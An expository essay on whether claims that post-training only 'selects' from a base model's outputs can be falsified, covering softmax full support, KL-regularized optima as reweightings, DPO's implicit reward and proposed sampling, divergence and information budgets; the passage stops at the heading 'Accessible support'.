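# Exponentially small base-model probabilities and whether selection accounts of fine-tuning can be falsified

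## Base models, post-training and the claim that training only selects

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and the result is a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. A post-trained model usually does these things far better than its base model. Selection accounts of post-training claim that this gain comes from raising the probability of things the base model could already produce, and that post-training adds nothing new.

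If that is right, pre-training limits what later training can achieve. Researchers disagree about whether it is, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, calls the question a "fundamental and unresolved debate". Part of the difficulty is in the words "could already produce", and explaining why requires a little of the arithmetic inside a language model.

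### How a model gives a probability to a text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model is autoregressive, meaning that each step depends on the prompt and the tokens produced so far. At every step, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 5, 2 and −10, the probabilities are about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.0000003. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so even a token with a very low score keeps some probability.

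To get the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) remark in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that every text of finite length has a probability above zero under any prompt, because that probability is a product of positive token probabilities. This property is called full support here. Their "recurrent" models include transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

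A response can have a probability above zero and still be extremely unlikely. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁶. Any particular page of fluent prose has a probability about this small, including a page the model has just written. Whether a model solves a problem depends on the total probability of all the correct responses, which can be large even when each response has a minute probability. The difficult cases are those where the total is also exponentially small, shrinking by some factor with each further step the solution needs.

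A model's full support may not carry over to the text sampled from it, because sampling software often cuts off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Both give every other token a probability of exactly zero.

### What further training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with good responses and adjust the network's weights to make those responses more probable. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took Codex, a model for writing Python, and trained it further on correctly written standalone functions. They called the result Codex-S. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems, the share that the model solved with a single attempt rose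 from 28.8% to 37.7%. The good responses used in supervised fine-tuning come from outside the model. When they come from a stronger model, researchers call this distillation.

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward needs no such examples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the model writes a response and an automatic checker returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the checker compares the answer with a known result. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. In practice, the model writes several responses to each problem, and the update makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

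The only outside input is the mark each response receives. If every response to a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. If one response in 200 succeeds and the model makes 16 attempts at each visit to the problem, about 92% of visits will contain no correct response. If only one in a trillion succeeds, no real training run would produce a correct response. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) traces the theoretical case for selection to training's dependence on what the model happens to write by itself.

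It is a good reason to suspect that this training only selects, but it does not prove it. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that rewards a success on an easy problem also shifts the probabilities on harder ones where the model has not yet succeeded, possibly in a useful direction.

### Measuring the change: KL divergence and pass@k

Many recipes for reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. In the version that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write down, training maximizes the average of

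R(x, y) − (1/β) log [π(y | x) / q(y | x)],

where R is the reward, q the base model, π the model in training and β a positive number that sets how weak the penalty is. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: the probability of a response after training divided by its probability under the base model. The average of that logarithm, taken over responses from the trained model, is the KL divergence,

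KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / q(y | x)],

with the sum running over all responses y. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when π gives some probability to a response that has none under q.

Chen and colleagues report that a single response from Codex passes the tests for one HumanEval problem with probability 0.005. Suppose that training raised this to 0.9 without changing the relative probabilities among the passing programs or among the failing ones. Each passing program would then have a density ratio of 0.9/0.005 = 180, and each failing one a ratio of 0.1/0.995, or about 0.1. The KL divergence would be 0.9 × ln 180 + 0.1 × ln 0.1005, or about 4.4 nats (6.4 bits). If the starting probability were one in a trillion, the same calculation would give about 35 bits.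 The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so it remains finite and fairly modest even for a solution too rare to find by sampling.

The other measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the problem with p = 0.005, pass@k is 0.5% with one attempt, 39% with a hundred and 99.3% with a thousand.

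In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n of responses, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible batches of k that contain no correct response. With one success in 200 responses and k = 100, the estimate is 0.5, because the lone success falls into exactly half of the possible batches. Putting the observed rate of 1/200 into the simpler formula would give 0.39. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and average their own estimator over all the problems in the set.

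A training run that lifts a success rate from 0.005 to 0.9 multiplies pass@1 by 180 but barely changes pass@1000. This is how pass@k became the favourite measure of people who think that training selects, because if the base model catches up when given enough attempts, the solutions would seem to have been there before training.

### Two forms of the selection account

The first form of the claim is about responses. Its best-known proponents, Yue and colleagues, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning and found that the base models overtook the trained ones at large k. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution, and that the base model sets an upper bound on the trained model's reasoning. They limit this claim to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as currently practised, and hold that distillation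 can introduce new reasoning patterns. Wu and colleagues defend a more cautious version, in which present methods mostly make existing successes more reliable and remove more solutions than they add. They also share a common intuition that this kind of training seems unlikely to draw advanced reasoning out of an arbitrary model such as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

The second form of the claim is about personas. A persona is a character or type of author that a base model can imitate because it has learned to continue texts by all sorts of people, real and fictional. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training elicits and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users of an AI assistant are mainly dealing with this character. A summary by their employer, Anthropic, also titled *The persona selection model*, places the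 refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas". Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is new, and they credit earlier writers, including Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues.

One can accept that post-training selects among personas and reject the claim that it selects among responses. In the forum copy of their post, *the persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues state that their view does not rule out new capabilities. Their example is the special syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools. No persona in the pre-training text knew this syntax, and the model learns during post-training that the Assistant does. Accepting only selection among responses is also possible, since pass@k curves don't measure anything about personas. Marks and colleagues discuss the broader opinion, common among some AI developers, that post-training mainly elicits capabilities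 the model already had. They say it is very poorly understood how true this is.

### The view that training builds skills

Other researchers think that reinforcement learning can produce abilities the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training improves the model's performance on small sub-tasks it can already solve and combines these into long chains of reasoning that were absent before. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) names two earlier works on this side: ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for unusually long, and experiments by Yuan and colleagues on combining known skills. In both, the trained models showed behaviours that the base model did not produce under extensive sampling.

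*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that a response's probability under the base model strongly affects how easily training can teach it, as one would expect if training only selects. But it also finds that training can teach behaviours with "negligible support in the base model" if the reward is correct and dense enough to give useful feedback often. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, doubts that the general question has an answer and holds that everything depends on what the particular base model can do before training.

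### What would count against the claim?

It is hard to say what the two positions disagree about. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.9. One side says the model has acquired a behaviour that had negligible support in the base model. The other can reply that this is selection by definition, because training raised a probability that was already positive. Both descriptions of the change are accurate.

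*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) summarizes several studies as having observed that the fine-tuned model cannot generate responses "outside the support of the base model". Taken literally, this common wording is trivially true because, as Welleck and colleagues remark, no finite text lies outside that support. Sampling could not test the literal claim either, because, as Qu notes, a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

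Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. For a solution of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one such draw succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Because this probability is above zero, a network with random weights "could already produce" the solution. GPT-2 also gives the solution a nonzero probability, so a lack of support cannot be what makes it a poor starting point for training in advanced reasoning.

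Codex shows how little the unrestricted claim explains. GPT models of similar size solved almost none of the HumanEval problems, even with 100 attempts at each. After training on 100 billion tokens of code, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. This training was post-training in the broad sense, though on the scale of a pre-training run. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a pre-trained GPT model did not improve the final result, though it made training converge faster. The skill evidently came from the code. But every program Codex wrote had a positive probability under GPT, so it is still true that GPT "could already produce it". The same statement would be true after any other training run, whatever the result, so it is unclear what an experiment could find that would make it false.

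## Why every fine-tuned model is a reweighting of its base model

The statement that GPT "could already produce" everything Codex wrote follows from the softmax function alone. Reweighting a base model means multiplying its probability for each response by some factor, then rescaling so the results add up to 1. Because softmax probabilities are never zero, some set of factors will turn the base model's probabilities into those of any fine-tuned model, whatever the training did.

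### The probability floor

Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of V tokens and that its scores always lie between −B and B. In a standard transformer with fixed weights such a B exists, because a normalization step limits the size of the vector from which the last layer computes the scores. A token is least probable when its own score is −B and every other score is B. The numerator of the softmax fraction is then e^(−B) and the denominator is at most V × e^B, so

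p(token) ≥ e^(−B) / (V e^B) = e^(−2B) / V.

The probability of a response of T tokens is a product of T such numbers:

p(y | x) ≥ (e^(−2B) / V)ᵀ.

With V = 100,000 and B = 15, each token has a probability of at least 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the minimum probability of a 100-token response is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰.

This floor is far below the 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ that uniformly random tokens would give. A trained model gives most sensible responses a probability much higher than the floor. But the floor holds for every response to every prompt, including a correct proof, the same proof with an error in its third line, and a comma repeated a hundred times.

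The floor also limits how far a model can diverge from the base model. No probability exceeds 1, so the density ratio of a 100-token response is at most one divided by the floor. The KL divergence of any distribution over such responses from the base model is therefore at most 100 × (30 + ln 100,000), or about 4,150 nats.

A softmax base model p₀ never assigns zero probability to an output, so the ratio q(y | x)/p₀(y | x) is always defined for a fine-tuned model q. Multiplying p₀ by this ratio gives q, which makes q a reweighting of p₀. This holds however q was produced, so any two softmax models with the same vocabulary are reweightings of each other. The base model is therefore also a reweighting of its fine-tuned version, and an untrained network with random weights is a reweighting of both.

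### The optimum of reward minus KL

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to a more specific kind of reweighting, in which the reward determines the factor. With β written in place of Wu and colleagues' 1/β, the objective is

J(π) = (average of r(x, y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ p₀).

A large β now holds the model close to its starting point. For a given prompt x, let Z(x) be the base model's average of exp(r(x, y)/β), and define

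π*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/p₀) + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into J makes the p₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation in an appendix. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The formula is older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and thinks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

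With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The success rate on the Codex problem would rise from 0.005 to 0.991, while a success rate of one in a trillion would reach only 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Lowering β weakens the penalty, and the optimal success rate on this second problem rises quickly, to 0.05% at β = 0.05, 6.7% at β = 0.04 and 90% at β = 0.0335. Li and Liu explain such jumps by comparing two responses. The rarer response becomes more likely than the more common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common response's starting probability to its own.

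If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the formula also limits the density ratio. The factor exp(r/β) is then at most exp(R/β). It is never below 1, so its average Z is at least 1 too, and

π*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ≤ exp(R/β).

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) call the largest density ratio the coverage coefficient. Their lower bounds on the computation needed for training include both this coefficient and exp(R/β).

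This bound can rule out some training outcomes because someone fixed the reward and the penalty before looking at the results. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training. If training raised a one-in-a-trillion success rate to 0.9, it cannot have ended at the optimum of that objective.

The bound holds only if R limits the total reward for a response, not just the reward for each step. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a counterexample with a process that ends at a random time. Each step offers one action with reward 1 and another with reward 0, and the starting model picks each with probability ½. The optimal model picks the rewarded action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)), so a path that takes it N times has a density ratio of (2p)ᴺ. With β = 1, a hundred such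 steps give a ratio of about 3 × 10¹⁶, whereas using the per-step limit as R would give a bound of only e^(1/β) ≈ 2.7.

The other condition is that p₀ must stay the same throughout training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures the penalty from whichever recent copy of the model generated the responses. Each exact step can then multiply a probability by up to exp(R/β), so n steps with the same reward can multiply it by up to exp(nR/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, two steps allow a factor of nearly 500 million.

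### Every outcome is the optimum for some reward

The formula can also run backwards. Take any model q with full support, and choose the reward

r(x, y) = β log [q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)].

Then exp(r/β) equals q/p₀, and Z is the sum of p₀ × (q/p₀) over all responses. That is the sum of q, which is 1. The optimum is therefore

π*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × q(y | x)/p₀(y | x) = q(y | x).

So q is the unique optimum for this reward. The construction works for any positive β and whether q solves every problem or none. The statement that post-training produces "the base model, reweighted by a reward" is therefore compatible with every possible result of training.

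Requiring the reward to be bounded does not rule out any fine-tuned model if both it and the base model satisfy the floor. For 100-token responses, log(q/p₀) then always lies between about −4,150 and 4,150, so the reward β log(q/p₀) is already bounded. Adding a constant to a reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so one can shift this reward to lie between 0 and about 8,300β. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, only a much smaller limit on R/β, set before training, could rule out any such model.

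This reward is contrived, since defining it requires already knowing q, and nobody trains a model this way. The content of a selection claim therefore has to come from the reward actually used in training. Suppose an ordinary verifier scores each response 1 or 0. All correct responses to a problem then receive the same factor, so their relative frequencies should stay as they were in the base model. If the base model wrote one correct proof ten times as often as another, the optimum does too. If the trained model preferred the second proof, training did not end at that optimum.

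Someone who says only that the trained model is a reweighting makes no such prediction. They can explain the reversed preference by choosing a different r, which the converse guarantees exists.

### Bayesian updating and implicit rewards

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the optimum as a case of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility holds, then rescales. They treat the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as representing the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and the optimum is the base model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates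 the proof for AI agents, where the reward scores a whole sequence of events instead of a single text.

The Bayesian reading does not by itself support selection. Conditioning only moves probability among possibilities that the prior already allowed, but the evidence can be arbitrarily informative. Suppose a juror begins by giving each of the eight billion people on Earth the same probability of having committed a crime, and ends the trial nearly certain that one particular person did it. The juror followed Bayes' rule throughout but did not know who the culprit was before the trial. The evidence supplied about 33 bits of information. Similarly, some evidence will take any full-support base model to any full-support trained model. The likelihood of that evidence given each response only has to be proportional to q/p₀.

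Korbak and colleagues dispute that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They don't claim that training adds nothing. They object that calling the penalized method reinforcement learning is "just a redescription" that happens to be correct for a particular choice of reward. The same objection applies to describing every trained model as a selection from its base model.

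Direct preference optimization puts the identity to practical use. Developers begin with pairs of responses and a record of which one a person preferred. The usual method fits a separate reward model to these choices and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues skip the reward model by solving the formula for r:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

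Here p_ref is the model at the start of this stage, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. They assume that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry model of preferences). The unknown Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, so the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ( β log [π(y₁ | x)/p_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x)/p_ref(y₂ | x)] ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

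Training then adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π/p_ref) the implicit reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and training makes the preferred response 100 times more probable and the other 10 times less probable. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69, which gives a 67% chance that the preferred response is chosen. The result is the same whether the preferred response started with a probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

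Rafailov and colleagues also prove that their method loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, the implicit reward of some model can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This is useful in a training method, because the change of variables rules out no reward that people's preferences might reflect. But it makes the implicit reward weaker as a description of what training did, because one exists for any pair of full-support models, including pairs unrelated by preference training.

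The reference model is usually already fine-tuned, but the final model is still a reweighting of the base model because the factors from each stage multiply. If supervised fine-tuning multiplies a response's probability by 50 and preference training then multiplies it by 4, the final model gives that response 200 times its base-model probability. The same holds for any number of stages.

### A random number with 40 digits

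Suppose somebody draws a 40-digit number at random, writes a sentence giving it as the serial number of a certain pump, and fine-tunes a model on that sentence until the model completes it correctly almost every time. Before training, the model might predict that 40 digits should follow, but it has no information about which ones, so the right number has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. After training, its probability is close to 1.

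This is a valid reweighting, with a density ratio of about 10⁴⁰ for the right completion. The natural logarithm of 10⁴⁰ is 92.1, so the reward that makes the trained model the exact optimum gives this completion about 92β. Li and Liu derive the same quantity for supervised fine-tuning in general. The distribution of the demonstrations, p_demo, is the optimum when the "energy" of a response is −β log(p_demo/p₀). This is the converse with the sign reversed, because low energy favours a response. Li and Liu add that supervised fine-tuning does not construct this energy and simply makes the demonstrations more probable.

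Picking one number out of 10⁴⁰ takes log₂ 10⁴⁰, or about 133 bits, of information, all of which came from the training sentence. The number was drawn after pre-training ended, so the base model's weights could not depend on it. If a different number had been drawn, the trained model would have been an equally good reweighting of the same base model. The base model "could already produce" all 10⁴⁰ candidates, so its ability to produce the right one was no evidence that its weights encoded that number.

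A verifier that accepted only the exact number would contain the same 133 bits, but the model could hardly learn them from it. At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take on the order of 10²³ years. If the pre-training text had instead contained the serial number and the base model already gave it 1% of the time, training would need a density ratio of just under 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a few hundred attempts would almost certainly include a success. Teaching the model the number and making it more reliable at recalling a number it already knows are both reweightings.

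A defender of selection may object that a serial number is a fact, whereas the dispute is about abilities such as reasoning. Restricting the claim to abilities is reasonable, but the restriction has to be added separately, because the formula does not distinguish facts from abilities.

As p₀ approaches zero, the energy of a demonstrated response grows without limit in magnitude, and Li and Liu take this breakdown of the formula to mark where elicitation ends and creation begins. The breakdown never occurs in a softmax model, because every response has a nonzero probability. The energy depends on the logarithm of p₀, so its magnitude is only about 92β for a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and about 4,150β for a 100-token response at the probability floor. Li and Liu themselves consider softmax support too weak a test of capability and rely instead on accessible support, meaning what a model can produce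 in practice within a stated budget.

### Where the identity fails

The identity holds for the full softmax probabilities but fails under truncated sampling. For example, if a model gives all ten digits about equal probability, top-k sampling with k = 5 allows only five of them at each position. The chance that every digit of a random 40-digit serial number is allowed is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Sampled this way, the base model almost always gives the serial number a probability of exactly zero, which no reweighting factor can make positive.

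Masks have a similar effect. When an application requires a fixed output format, the software can set the score of every disallowed token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Developers also sometimes add tokens to the vocabulary during post-training, and the base model has no score for these. The usual proofs exclude such cases by assumption. Dymetman requires a strictly positive base distribution, and Zhang requires both models to be positive on the same set of allowed responses.

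An output with a probability of exactly zero is literally outside the support, but which outputs have zero probability depends on the sampling settings. Raising k from 5 to 10 would bring the serial number back into the support without changing any of the network's weights, so it would be odd to say that this gave the model a new capability.

The target distribution can also contain zeros. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that assigns zero probability to texts with curse words and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for all other texts. No finite reward produces such a target, and a softmax network with finite scores can only approach it.

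Computers also store probabilities with limited precision. The smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that multiplied out the floor of 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ would get zero. Adding logarithms avoids this, since −4,150 is easy to store. Even a single token's probability of 10⁻¹⁸ rounds to zero in the 16-bit half-precision format, where the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Zhang notes that the program generating responses and the program doing the training can assign different probabilities even with identical weights, because they use different sampling settings, rounding and numerical routines. The base model's probability for a very rare response may therefore depend on which program computes it.

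Another limitation is that the formula for π* describes the best possible end point of training, while real runs stop after a finite number of steps. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealized case in which every response has its own adjustable score and the updates contain no sampling noise. In the plain version of the method, the gap between the current and optimal scores shrinks by the same proportion at each step. If it shrinks by 1% per step, 37% of the gap remains after 100 steps.

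Their equations imply that a run starting from the base model is then at p₀ × exp(0.63 r/β), rescaled, which is the exact optimum for a penalty about 1.6 times as strong. In this idealized case, stopping early is equivalent to penalizing more heavily. Something similar seems to hold in practice, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set threshold.

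In practice, training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled responses, and in the version that Wang and colleagues study, a correct response with a very small probability can add a lot of noise. The responses also share one set of weights, so the network may be unable to represent π*. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Zhang has to rule it out by assumption for his results on exact fits.

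Many recipes for training on verifiable rewards also leave out the KL penalty, so the formula for π* doesn't apply to them. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum without the penalty puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. If only one response has the top score, the optimal model writes it every time. If correct responses score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, any distribution confined to correct responses is optimal, including one that always gives the same correct response. The reward doesn't determine which of these distributions a run approaches, so the result depends on the starting model, the training algorithm and the responses sampled during training.

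For these reasons, a trained model will usually differ from the optimum for the reward its developers used. But the network still ends in a softmax, so if it keeps the base model's vocabulary and nothing is truncated or masked, it is still a reweighting of the base model. It is then also the exact optimum for the contrived reward β log(q/p₀).

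## What a selection claim must add before an experiment can refute it

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observation. "All swans are white" does this, because one black swan would refute it. But no failed search can refute "Somewhere there is a white raven", because there is always somewhere else to look. The claim that a base model "could already produce" a solution has the same problem, because no finite number of failed attempts contradicts it.

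The comparison is generous to the selection claim, because white ravens might not exist, whereas softmax guarantees the positive probability. A defender of selection can learn something from an experiment only by naming in advance a result that would count against the claim.

### Failed tests and auxiliary assumptions

Even a claim that rules out some results can survive when one of them occurs. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this point to knowledge in general, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

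Keeping a theory by rejecting an auxiliary assumption can be good science. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an extra planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Both explanations made a new prediction, so astronomers could find out that the first was right and the second was wrong.

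Suppose a trained model solves a problem nine times in ten, while its base model fails 1,000 times in a row. A defender of selection can reply that the researchers should have sampled more, prompted better or decoded differently.

Sampling more is a fair suggestion, since 1,000 failures only make success rates above about 0.3% implausible. (At that rate, 1,000 straight failures would happen 5% of the time.) But the suggestion makes no testable prediction unless the defender also states a minimum success rate. If the defender now proposes a rate of at least 10⁻⁵, for example, about 300,000 straight failures would count against this new prediction just as strongly.

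Better prompting can also be a reasonable request. Base models continue text, so they may follow a bare question with another question, and a worked example in the prompt can fix this. But a prompt can also contain the solution. For example, a base model can copy a 40-digit serial number from the prompt that it would never have guessed. Less obviously, somebody who tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the one that produces the right answer has used up to 10 bits of information about that answer. Choosing the prompt by how well it works on other problems avoids this.

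The decoding method can greatly change how often a model succeeds. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices between two options, and the base model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 each time. Ordinary sampling makes all 20 choices correctly about once in 27,000 attempts. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, succeeds every time. If the correct options had a probability of 0.4 instead, greedy decoding would never succeed.

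People who think that training creates abilities can also explain away unfavorable results. If the base model catches up after many attempts, they can attribute its successes to lucky guesses. If the trained model falls behind, they can say that its responses have become less varied even though its reasoning has improved, or that the training run was too short. Any of these explanations may be true, but both sides need to say before the experiment which assumptions they accept.

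### Sampling and divergence budgets

The simplest limit to add is a sampling budget. The Decoder, a news site covering AI, quotes Yue as writing that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve". Taken literally, this is trivially true of any softmax model. A testable version would be that, with a stated prompt and decoding method, the base model has a success rate of at least one in 1,000 on every problem that the trained model solves at least half the time. One problem that the trained model solves reliably and the base model fails in all 10,000 attempts would refute it, because a base model with the claimed success rate would have only about a 0.00005 probability of failing every time. Some sampling studies include such a cutoff, usually written ε, in their definition of support.

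Another option is to limit the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model. Let p be the base model's success rate on some problem, and suppose that training makes every response correct. The change that achieves this with the smallest divergence removes the incorrect responses and divides the probability of each correct one by p. Every remaining response then has a density ratio of 1/p, so the divergence is ln(1/p).

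| Base success rate p | Expected attempts to first success (1/p) | Time at 1,000 attempts per second | Smallest KL divergence for certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1 second | 6.9 nats (10.0 bits) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 11.6 days | 20.7 nats (29.9 bits) |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ years | 92.1 nats (132.9 bits) |

The expected number of attempts is the exponential of the divergence. If the success rate falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰, the divergence becomes only about 4.4 times as large, but the expected number of attempts increases by a factor of 10³¹.

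This makes it easy to misread a modest divergence as evidence that the base model could have found the solution. Over a 1,000-token response, 92.1 nats is only 0.092 nats per token. Raising each token's probability by 10%, say from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the probability of the whole response by more than 10⁴¹.

Whether a divergence is small depends on the logarithm of the sampling budget, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 attempts. If a trained model always solves a problem and its divergence on that problem is 5 nats, the base model must have a success rate of at least e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. It then needs no more than about 150 attempts on average, which is well within the budget. A divergence of 92.1 nats guarantees a success rate of only 10⁻⁴⁰.

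This calculation gives the divergence for whole responses to a single problem. An average over many problems can hide a large change on a few of them. If training produced a divergence of 92.1 nats on one problem in a thousand and none on the rest, the average would be about 0.09 nats.

A divergence budget is easy to test, because researchers can sample responses from the trained model and average their log density ratios. A claim that training stays within 10 nats on every problem rules out raising a success rate from 10⁻⁹ to 0.9, which takes at least 18.3 nats. But a model can exceed the budget without learning to solve anything. For example, if it learns only to begin every answer with a fixed phrase to which the base model gave a probability of 10⁻⁹, it uses 20.7 nats.

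### Limiting the information and the unit of selection

A third limit restricts the information that training may supply, so unlike a divergence budget, it takes account of where the change came from. A checker that marks a response right or wrong supplies at most one bit, and much less when the result is predictable. Each mark supplies 0.011 bits on average at a success rate of one in 1,000, and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits at a success rate of 10⁻⁹. Picking out a solution as rare as the latter takes about 30 bits, and therefore about a billion marks, which matches the expected number of attempts in the table.

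Demonstrations can supply information much faster. For example, a single training sentence supplied all 133 bits of the serial number. A defender of selection could therefore claim that a particular gain required only a checker's marks on the model's own responses. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the base model on solutions from a stronger model and another on the base model's own responses that passed the checker. If only the first copy improved, the claim would be false.

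Li and Liu call for a similar comparison when researchers test whether reinforcement learning is better than supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary demonstrations may contain none of the rare successes that a checker can pick out. If reinforcement learning then does better, its advantage may come from the checker rather than the training algorithm. They think supervised fine-tuning on responses selected by a reward or a checker would be a fairer baseline.

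The claim also has to specify what training selects. If training selects exact wordings, the claim fails immediately, since almost any long response is too rare for the base model to repeat. If it selects any response with the right final answer, a lucky guess counts as much as a proof. A method of solution is a more sensible choice. A researcher could then refute the claim by finding a method that the trained model uses regularly and the base model never uses within the sampling budget.

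A weaker claim is that training selects among steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time when the earlier ones are right. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, even though every step is common. Researchers can test this claim by cutting the trained model's solutions just before each step and letting the base model continue from there. If the base model almost never produces a step that the solution needs, selection among steps does not explain the gain.

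Whether learning counts as selection can depend on the size of the steps. Each digit of the random serial number has a probability of about 0.1 given the digits before it. If a step is a single digit, and a step counts as available when its probability is at least 1%, then learning the serial number counts as selection, even though the chance of guessing the whole number is one in 10⁴⁰. A claim about steps therefore also needs a limit on information, or at least steps large enough to be meaningful, such as applying a theorem or writing a loop.

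Claims about personas require a list of the personas or an independent way to measure what they can do. Otherwise, a defender can explain any surprising behaviour by adding a persona that behaves that way. A mixture of personas cannot give a response a higher probability than the persona most likely to give it. So if the set is fixed, the claim would be refuted if the trained model often gave a response that every persona in the set was very unlikely to give.

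### Accessible support

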